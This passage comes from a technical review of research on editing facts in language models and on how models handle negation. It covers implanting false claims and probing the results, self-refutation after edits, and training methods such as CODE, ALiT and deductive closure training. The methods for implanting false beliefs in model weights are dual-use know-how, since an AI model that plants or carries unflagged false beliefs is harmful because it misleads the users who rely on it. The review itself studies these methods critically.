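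The training statements were Spanish–English translations, such as "The word 'y' means 'and'", and their negations. Some of the negations were true, so the probe could not do well by labeling every statement containing "not" as false.

The table shows the average probabilities before and after training. The last column is the sum of the averages for the related claims and their negations, and this sum would be 1 in a coherent model.

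| Model and topic | Implanted claim | Related claims | Their negations | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 1.09 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 1.20 → 1.25 |
| 3B, mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 | 1.23 → 1.11 |
| 8B, cakes | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 | 0.87 → 0.80 |
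| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.97 → 0.88 |
| 8B, mathematics | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 | 0.98 → 0.88 |

The negations became less probable in five of the six cases, as they should. The paper concludes that the models have coherent belief structures rather than isolated associations, but the results only partly support this. In the smaller model, the related claims about cakes rose by 0.27 while their negations fell by only 0.06. In the larger model, the related claims about cakes and the dwarf planet fell along with their negations. All three of the larger model's sums of claim and negation probabilities ended up further from 1 than they began.

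A general change in the probe's output may explain some of this. In the larger model, the probe's average score for about 20 plainly true statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China, dropped from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83 after training on the false claims. If the probe scores true statements of all kinds lower, a lower score for a negation doesn't show that the model has drawn the right conclusion from the new fact. The sums before training also show that the probe's outputs are not calibrated probabilities.

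The study's main warning is that training a model on false facts damages its general ability to tell truth from falsehood, though the cause may be training on unusual text, whether or not the text is false. The gap between the average scores of true and false statements shrank from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79 in the smaller model, and from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 in the larger. Fitting a new probe after training didn't remove the effect. Training the larger model on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap at 0.88 and 0.89, but training it on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, a bigger drop than the false baking instructions caused.

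The study also found that scores near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle, so a model's confidence in an old fact may not protect that fact from change. This can be true even though Slocum and colleagues found that implausible claims are harder to implant, because a claim can gain more than another and still end with a lower score. In the larger model, the claim about cakes gained 0.38 and ended at 0.47, while the one about the dwarf planet gained only 0.09 but ended at 0.94.

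### Giving the new answer and then taking it back

An edited model can affirm and reject the new fact in the same reply. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited a model to answer that cricket was created in Australia. When asked, the model first answered Australia, then explained that cricket was invented in England and settled on England. A sentence-completion test would count this edit as a success, because the test stops at "Australia".

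The researchers measured how often this happens in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used direct questions with a request to think step by step, and multiple-choice questions that offered the old and new answers. The multiple-choice prompts also included an instruction to describe the subject, which makes the model's earlier knowledge more likely to appear in the reply. Another model judged the replies, counting one as self-refuting only if it asserted the new fact, explicitly negated it and did not return to it at the end.

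If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of edits for which the model asserted the new fact in answer to direct questions, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of those with at least one self-refuting reply, then

$$\text{self-refutation rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

The table gives this rate in percent for two sets of edits from MQuAKE. One set contains invented changes, such as a different origin for cricket, and the other contains real changes, such as Humza Yousaf replacing Nicola Sturgeon as head of Scotland's government. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA, WISE sends questions about edited facts through a separate store of edits, and CODE is the researchers' own method.

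| Method | Llama, invented changes | Qwen, invented changes | Llama, real changes | Qwen, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 47.3 | 29.2 | 16.4 | 20.1 |
| MEMIT | 24.2 | 29.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4 | 30.8 | 5.4 | 30.1 |
| EMMET | 22.9 | 25.9 | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 74.5 | 9.5 | 33.7 |
| CODE | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These rates overstate how often a user would see a self-refuting reply, because an edit counts if even one reply refutes itself. If each of five replies had an independent 5% chance of refuting itself, the rate would be about 23%. The multiple-choice questions also show the model the old answer. With direct questions alone, the rates on Llama ranged from 4.1% to 29.3%.

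The real changes are a weaker test because the unedited models had already learned many of them. This makes AlphaEdit's 30.1% on Qwen more striking, since the edit often installed a fact the model probably had, and its output still argued against that fact.

Li and colleagues see self-refutation as an inherent flaw of overwriting single facts. Their main evidence comes from an unedited Qwen model. They started its reply with "The answer is" and the new answer, then let it continue. It refuted the new answer in 95.6% of cases. Damage from editing can't have caused these refutations, because the model's weights were unchanged.

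But an unedited model is right to "correct" Australia to England, because it has been taught nothing new and the words put into its reply are false. The experiment shows what would happen if an edit changed only the first words of an answer. Most of the real edits did considerably better, with rates of about 20% to 50% on the invented changes, so they must have changed more than the opening words. WISE on Qwen, at 74.5%, came closest to the unedited model.

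### Explaining why the fact changed

When Li and colleagues put a short news article in the prompt explaining how the new fact had come about, the unedited model's self-refutation rate fell from 95.6% to 6.6%. For cricket, the article described the discovery of documents from the 1790s that showed people playing the game in Australia. CODE (Causal On-policy Distillation for Editing) tries to build the effect of such an article into the weights:

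1. A language model writes an article for each edit, using background information about the people or things involved. A second model checks that the article states the new fact, explicitly rejects the old one and gives a plausible cause.
2. The unedited model answers questions with the article in its prompt. The researchers select the reasoning that makes the new answer most likely, and fine-tune a copy of the model to produce it without the article.
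3. The copy then writes its own answers without the article. At each token, training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the unedited model with the article.

If $q$ is the question, $N$ the article, $y$ the copy's answer and $p_0$ the unedited model, the last step minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid q, N, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

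Because the copy generates $y$ itself, the training covers the words after the new answer, where self-refutation happens. If the copy generates "Cricket was created in Australia. However," the loss compares its predictions for the next word with those of a model that has the article in its context. ROME and MEMIT optimise only for the new answer.

CODE also improved reasoning from the new facts. After CODE, Llama correctly answered 67.0% of two-step questions about the invented changes, compared with 14.0% after AlphaEdit. When asked to explain the new answer, it gave the article's reason about 70% of the time, so it had learned more than a replacement word. The method is slow. A single edit took more than nine minutes on one graphics card, although editing 90 facts together reduced this to under a minute each.

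Removing the article from both training steps raised the self-refutation rate from 6.5% to 22.7% on Llama and from 5.8% to 54.4% on Qwen. The researchers attribute the article's benefit to its causal explanation. But the article also explicitly rejects the old fact, and this comparison removed both at once. Much of the benefit may have come from telling the model that the old answer, England, was wrong. Testing one article that rejects England without giving a cause, and another that gives a cause without mentioning England, would separate the two effects.

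The distinction matters for correcting mistakes. If Velmora's government moved from Tarsk to Ostrel last year, newspapers will have reported the move and its reasons, and a developer can train the model on those reports. If Tarsk was never the capital, the training article would instead have to explain how the mistake arose, perhaps from an old atlas that confused the largest city with the seat of government.

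## Why does "not" sometimes fail to change the answer, and can training repair it?

A "not" in a prompt usually affects a language model's processing, but often too weakly to change the answer. Further training can repair much of this weakness, but processing "not" in a prompt is a different ability from storing in the weights that a particular claim is false.

Suppose Ostrel is the capital of Velmora, and two models are asked which city is not the capital. Both wrongly answer "Ostrel", but for different reasons. The first model has stored Tarsk as the capital and processes the "not" correctly. The second has stored Ostrel as the capital but ignores the "not". Improving how models process negation would correct only the second model's answer. Most research on negation studies this processing, so it may help explain why training on a denial fails to change what a model has stored, but we can't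 use it to tell whether the stored fact has changed.

### Registering "not" without changing the answer

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models of about 7 billion weights on 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt might be "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", where "frog" is a right answer, and its partner "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "dog" is. The researchers compared the logits of the two answers, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $\ell_P(w)$ is the logit of word $w$ after prompt $P$, the difference between two words is

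$$\Delta(P; a, b) = \ell_P(a) - \ell_P(b)$$

Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the prompts without and with the negation, and $y_+$ and $y_-$ their right answers. Then over all pairs

$$\text{negative accuracy} = \text{share with } \Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > 0$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{share with } \Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+)$$

Positive accuracy is the share of prompts without negation for which $y_+$ scores higher. Suppose a model gives "frog" 12 and "dog" 5 after the first prompt, and "frog" 9 and "dog" 8 after the second. Adding "not" has cut the lead of "frog" from 7 points to 1, so the pair counts towards sensitivity, but the model still gets the negated prompt wrong.

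This happened often. Positive accuracy was 92% to 97% and sensitivity 95% to 98%, but negative accuracy was only 45% to 58%, where guessing would score 50%. Sensitivity is lenient because it counts any shift in the right direction, however small, but the shifts were larger than those for randomly chosen answer words, so they aren't noise. Negative accuracy rose only to between 53% and 64% when the researchers averaged over several acceptable answers, so the choice of "dog" as the one right answer doesn't explain the low accuracy.

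### Attention that works against "not"

Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own weights for how much information to take from each earlier token. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some heads in the later layers link "amphibian" straight to "frog", regardless of the "not". They tested this by restricting attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each token could attend only to itself and to the first token. The first token is a meaningless marker that tends to receive a head's attention when no other token is relevant. Between 64% and 80% of the last token's attention already goes to these two tokens, so the change is less disruptive than it sounds.

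With the best choice of layer, negative accuracy rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, for example from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Positive accuracy had almost reached its normal level by that layer, so the later attention helped little on these prompts. But the change closed only a fifth to two-fifths of the gap between negative and positive accuracy, even though the researchers chose the layer using the same prompts. Shortcuts in late attention therefore cause some of the errors, but they are probably not the main cause.

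The researchers also tested copies of OLMo2, an open model, saved at different points in pre-training. Its negative accuracy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing on negated prompts would have kept it near 50%, so the drop suggests that OLMo2 first learned which words go together. The model was sensitive to negation from early in training, but the effect of "not" took longer to outweigh those associations.

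The attention heads that matter for processing negation can differ from one test to another. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces much of GPT-2 Small's sensitivity to negation to a few heads. Disabling them made the model less sensitive to negation on the main test sentences but more sensitive on a second dataset, xNot360. A developer who removed or retrained heads based on one test could therefore make the model worse on another.

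### How a model finds a different answer

A model could respond to "not an amphibian" by lowering the scores of amphibians (suppression) or by forming a representation of the whole phrase that favours other animals (construction). Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could use the hidden state at the end of the phrase to tell almost perfectly whether the phrase contained "not". Attention around layer 14 then carried information about the phrase to the end of the prompt. When the researchers translated the output of these attention layers into words, "not gas" favoured "solid" and "not in Asia" favoured "America".

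They found such words for more than 80% of prompts, and found suppressed words related to the original concept for more than 30%. They conclude that construction is the main mechanism. A language model checked the top ten words at each of nine layers for related words, which gave 90 chances of a match per prompt, so some matches could be accidental. They are unlikely to all be accidental, though, because the matches peaked at layer 14, and disabling attention around that layer sharply lowered negative accuracy.

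*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* emphasizes suppression more, perhaps because its questions each reject a single answer. "What is not the capital of Spain?" rules out Madrid and leaves every other city open, whereas "not an amphibian" calls for another kind of animal.

In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the negation shifted the hidden state at the end of the prompt in much the same direction for all kinds of questions. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift has three effects in later layers:

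- Some attention heads take in less information from words such as "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads take in more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain neurons, the small units in the feed-forward networks, raise the score of a particular city, such as Paris.

The neurons tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. If Paris is the favourite, this works well for "What is not the capital of Spain?", but the model is likely to get "What is not the capital of France?" wrong. The model doesn't seem to use its knowledge of the correct answer to the original question to decide what to exclude.

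### When suppression is too weak

The researchers tested eight models on such questions, using only those that the model had answered correctly without the "not". The models repeated their answers in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a chatbot might reasonably assume the "not" is a mistake.

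When the model failed to change its answer, negation had the same internal effects as when it succeeded, but they were weaker. The clearest example is one attention head in layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B. When the model changed its answer, negation cut this head's attention to words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its answer, attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some forms of negation ("not", "isn't", "never" or "by no means") and failed with others. On these questions, the head's attention was still higher in failures (16.2%) than in successes (8.5%), so differences between easy and hard questions don't explain the pattern.

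The researchers tested whether stronger suppression would help in 606 failures. When they removed what five suppression heads took from words such as "Spain", the model still repeated its answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the effect of the negation on 256 neurons lowered the rate to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%. Intervening on the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons had far less effect. The neurons therefore matter much more than the heads, at least in failures.

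Models repeat confident answers more often, but the measurements don't show that the heads retrieve those answers more strongly. In Gemma 3 12B, the five heads supported the original answer no more when the model failed to change it than when it succeeded, and in the smaller Gemma 3 4B they supported it less in failures. Some other part of the network must account for at least some of the confidence.

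### Why this matters for training on denials

These mechanisms suggest one way that training on a denial could produce a leak. Suppose a model has stored Tarsk as the capital of Velmora. After "The capital of Velmora is not", a working negation mechanism lowers the score of "Tarsk" and raises the scores of other cities, which is right given what the model has stored. But fine-tuning on "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk" trains the model to predict "Tarsk" at that point.

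The model could therefore reduce the loss by dropping the old answer, by strengthening the link between Velmora and Tarsk, or by suppressing less after "not". The last option would leave the old mistake in place. Before training, a model that handles "not" better is less likely to predict "Tarsk" after it, so the training has to change more.

This is an inference from how models process prompts, since neither of the 2026 studies taught a model denials of particular facts. It fits the results researchers got when they edited models with denials, but so does a simpler explanation, that the edits never penalised the affirmative version of the claim.

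### Penalising the wrong word

In an early repair, *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) changed the training loss for BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, to apply that kind of penalty. Before this change, BERT's first choice was "Apple" for both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by", with the same probability.

The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and used grammatical rules to negate them. Each training example put the original sentence first and the negated one second, with a blank in place of a key word. A Velmoran version would be "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk. The capital of Velmora is not ___." The training then lowered the probability of the original word, $x_u$, using what is called an unlikelihood loss:

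$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\log\big(1 - p(x_u \mid \text{both sentences})\big)$$

This reverses the usual loss. If the model gives "Tarsk" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 2.3, and if the probability is 0.1, it is about 0.1. In other examples, the second sentence repeated the first without negation, and a Kullback–Leibler term kept the model's predictions close to what they had been before training:

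$$L_{\text{KL}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{before}}\,\|\,p\big)$$

The first sentence is included because a negated sentence isn't always false. A reader can't tell from "He did not advocate improvements" alone whether "improvements" is the wrong word, but it is clearly wrong when the sentence follows "He advocated improvements".

The resulting model, BERTNOT, did better on negated facts that it hadn't trained on. Averaged over four datasets, the share of blanks that it filled with the excluded word fell from 9% to 4%, while its accuracy on ordinary facts hardly changed. On two of the datasets, training with the Kullback–Leibler term alone produced much of the improvement. On T-REx, the largest source of errors, only the unlikelihood loss helped, cutting the error rate from 21.4% to 11.9%. Removing the first sentence from each example eliminated that gain. The method didn't help BERT-large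 at the same learning rate, and a rate high enough to reduce the errors damaged the model's ordinary knowledge.

BERTNOT learned to read "not", but its training gave it no new denials to store. Each prompt contained the fact, and the Kullback–Leibler term preserved the model's answers to sentences without "not". If BERT had wrongly stored Tarsk as the capital, BERTNOT would probably have kept the mistake. To store the denial, a developer could apply the unlikelihood loss to "Tarsk" after "The capital of Velmora is". That would penalise the wrong answer directly, but only in the wordings that the training covered, and it wouldn't teach the model what to answer instead.

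Models without such training did worse when the affirmative sentence came first. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave GPT-Neo models prompts such as "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of". The models produced the excluded word far more often than with the negated sentence alone. Larger models also did worse than smaller ones. That trend did not hold on the newer questions, where Gemma 3 changed its answer in 39% of cases with 4 billion weights, 47% with 12 billion and 63% with 27 billion.

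### Training on true and false sentences

If models handle "not" poorly because their training data contains too little of it, training on more negated sentences should help. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated 381,300 true and false sentences from WordNet, a database of word meanings. About two-thirds contained a negation. For example, "Bills are never part of birds" is false, and "Bills are never part of human bodies" is true.

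Before fine-tuning, Google's Flan-T5 judged 96.1% of negated sentences of the first kind correctly but only 6.2% of the second kind, because it called nearly every negated sentence false. Fine-tuning fixed this, and Flan-T5 reached 94.1% accuracy overall. Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Meta's Llama, reached 95.7%. The test sentences were about different facts from the training sentences.

But the fix depended on training with both kinds of sentence:

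| Vicuna's training sentences | Accuracy on affirmative sentences | Accuracy on sentences with a negated verb |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Affirmative only | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| Negated only | 4.5% | 96.1% |

A score of 4.5% is far worse than guessing, so the model must have applied a consistent rule that was wrong for affirmative sentences. It had probably learned to answer "false" when the two things were related and "true" when they weren't. That rule is right for nearly all the negated sentences, and nothing in the training showed that it applied only to them. Training in which every document is labeled false has the same weakness.

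This result suggests that training a model on verdicts about denials alone is risky. If every training statement resembles "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk" and has the verdict "true", the model may also give "true" for "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk". The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, because it tested a general habit on new facts and not the model's memory of a particular denial. Adding the affirmed version with the verdict "false" may prevent the error and takes little extra work.

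Other kinds of generalization were uneven. After training on affirmative sentences and sentences whose whole clause was negated, Vicuna got only 34.6% right when the negation covered just part of a sentence, as in "Bricks are made of clay in no context". Training on the partial negations instead gave 95.1% accuracy on whole-clause ones. Training on only one of the dataset's 11 sentence patterns never produced a model that did well on all the others. García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that the models were exploiting surface patterns. That seems right for the pattern tests, but training on several types of negation did generalize to the rest, with about 95% accuracy.

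In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) trained models on two tasks built from ordinary text, so they didn't need labelled facts. In one task, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation. In the other, it decides whether a second sentence is the one that followed the first or a version with its negation added or removed. For instance, "It didn't display any images" is a sensible continuation of "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" isn't.

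They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on up to a million pairs of sentences, then fine-tuned them on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations. It includes edited versions of the passages, some with the negation removed or its scope changed. Training on the second task raised the smaller RoBERTa model's accuracy from 48.2% to 57.3%. The share of questions it answered correctly for every version of a passage, which is better evidence of reading than accuracy, rose from 2.4% to 17.6% but was still low. For the larger RoBERTa model, that share rose less, from 29.6% to 34.8% at best.

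The models also almost stopped filling negated blanks with the excluded word. On T-REx, the smaller RoBERTa's error rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. Rezaei and Blanco point out that a model could also get an error rate close to zero by answering at random whenever a blank was negated. The same criticism applies to BERTNOT's scores. It is a particular concern for the larger RoBERTa, because its accuracy on the ordinary T-REx facts fell from 15.5% to 3.7% after training on both tasks together.

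### Correcting confident answers more strongly

The October 2026 study of negated questions also introduced a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), based on its diagnosis that suppression is too weak. ALiT enlarges the change that "not" already makes to the model's logits until another answer scores highest. The required margin is larger when the model was more confident of its original answer.

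Let $x$ be the original question and $x^{\text{neg}}$ the negated one, and let $\text{logit}_0$ be the logits of the untrained model for the first token of the answer. The target is

$$\widetilde{\text{logit}}(\beta) = \text{logit}_0(x) + \beta\,\big[\text{logit}_0(x^{\text{neg}}) - \text{logit}_0(x)\big], \qquad \beta \geq 1$$

With $\beta = 1$, the target is the model's own response to the negated question. Let $m$ be the gap between the top two answers to the original question. ALiT uses the smallest $\beta$, up to 20, for which some other answer scores at least $m$ higher than the original top answer.

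For example, suppose a model scores "Tarsk" 10 and "Ostrel" 6 when asked for the capital of Velmora, so $m = 4$. Negating the question lowers "Tarsk" by 2 to 8 and raises "Ostrel" by 1 to 7, so the model still wrongly answers "Tarsk". The target scores are therefore $10 - 2\beta$ and $6 + \beta$, and a $\beta$ of about 2.7 puts "Ostrel" ahead by 4. If the model had preferred "Tarsk" less strongly at first, scoring it 8, $m$ would be 2 and a $\beta$ of about 1.3 would give "Ostrel" the required lead of 2.

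Training then moves the model's answers to negated questions towards the target distribution $\tilde p$, while a second term keeps its answers to the original questions the same:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^{\text{neg}})\,\|\,\tilde{p}\big)\big] + \lambda L_{\text{orig}}$$

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from one dataset, which raised the share of that dataset's negated questions for which it changed its answer from 58.1% to 96.6%. The next table shows averages for five datasets not used in training. The alternatives were unlikelihood training, fine-tuning on a different answer taken from a similar question, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each category.

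| Method | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning on another answer | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO suppressed the original answer so strongly that the model often didn't name a city when the question asked for one. Fine-tuning kept the answers sensible but taught the model to rely on a few stock replies. When the original answer was itself a stock reply, fine-tuning made the model worse, lowering the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT raised that share to 40.2% on these questions and to 67.1% on others. These two figures are hard to reconcile with ALiT's much higher overall rates, but they suggest that it avoids the worst of the stock-reply problem.

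ALiT is the most convincing of these methods for repairing how a model reads "not". But it doesn't remove a false belief, and its second term works against removing one, because a model that answers "Tarsk" to the plain question before training is supposed to give the same answer afterwards. Its new answer to the negated question could well be "Ostrel", which would be wrong because the model had read "not" correctly but applied it to a false belief.

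### Training a model on what it infers

Deductive closure training bears more directly on what a model stores. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, start with a statement, called the seed, and have the model write other statements that it implies or contradicts. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. If $r_j$ are the statements, including the seed, and $t_j$ is 1 for true and 0 for false, a full set of verdicts $T$ has the probability

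$$p(T) = \prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

The method keeps only consistent sets, in which a true seed makes its implications true and its contradictions false, and picks the most probable one. Take the seed "Tarsk is the capital of Velmora", to which the model gives a probability of 0.6:

| Statement | Relation to the seed | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| Ambassadors to Velmora live in Tarsk | Implied | 0.3 |
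| Ostrel is the capital of Velmora | Contradicts it | 0.6 |
| Velmora's seat of government is Ostrel | Contradicts it | 0.8 |

If the seed is true, the others must be true, false and false, and the set has a probability of $0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \approx 0.014$. If the seed is false, the best verdicts on the others give a probability of $0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.134$. The second set is more than nine times as probable, so the model rejects a statement that it would have accepted if it had judged that statement alone. It then trains on the statements it accepted. For true/false tests, it also trains on rejected statements, written in a form such as "Verify the following statement: Tarsk is the capital of Velmora. False".

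This form can store a denial without using "not", as can an edit that targets the word "False". But unless the loss is computed only on that word, training also makes the model more likely to write the claim in its affirmative form.

Without outside information, the method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on CREAK, a set of claims about people and things, from 71.7% to 83.5%. The researchers also tested the model on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US or in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to between 12.0% and 20.4%.

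That drop overstates the gain in coherence. A model that gives the same verdict twice is right about exactly one claim in the pair, so the reported accuracies also reveal how often it called both false:

| Training | Both called true | Both called false | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| Contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
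| Implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

Part of the improvement came from the model becoming more inclined to answer "false". Training on the seeds alone also accounted for most of the increase in pairs with both verdicts correct. The method may encourage this bias, because a false seed places no restrictions on the other statements, while a true seed must be consistent with all of them. Anyone using the method to teach a model that a claim is false would need to check that the model hadn't also become more likely to reject true claims.

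The researchers also used the method to install new facts, which they treated as true from the start. On MQuAKE questions that required combining a new fact with others, the version that used the most inferences got 30.0% right after ten edits, compared with 11.1% for MEMIT and 0.7% for fine-tuning on the edits alone. After 1,000 edits, it got 15.4% right, compared with 0.6% for MEMIT and 4.1% for fine-tuning. Most answers were still wrong, but training on the consequences of a fact clearly helped the model use it. These edits replaced one answer with another, so the results are evidence about storing facts in general, not bare denials.

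A bare denial has fewer useful consequences than a positive claim. If Ostrel is the capital, the national government has its official seat there. If Tarsk is not the capital, it follows only that other statements calling it the capital are false. A model could generate many such statements and be trained to reject them, which would cover more wordings than a single sentence does. It would still need training on the plain question, "What is the capital of Velmora?", so that it rules out Tarsk and says it doesn't know the right city.
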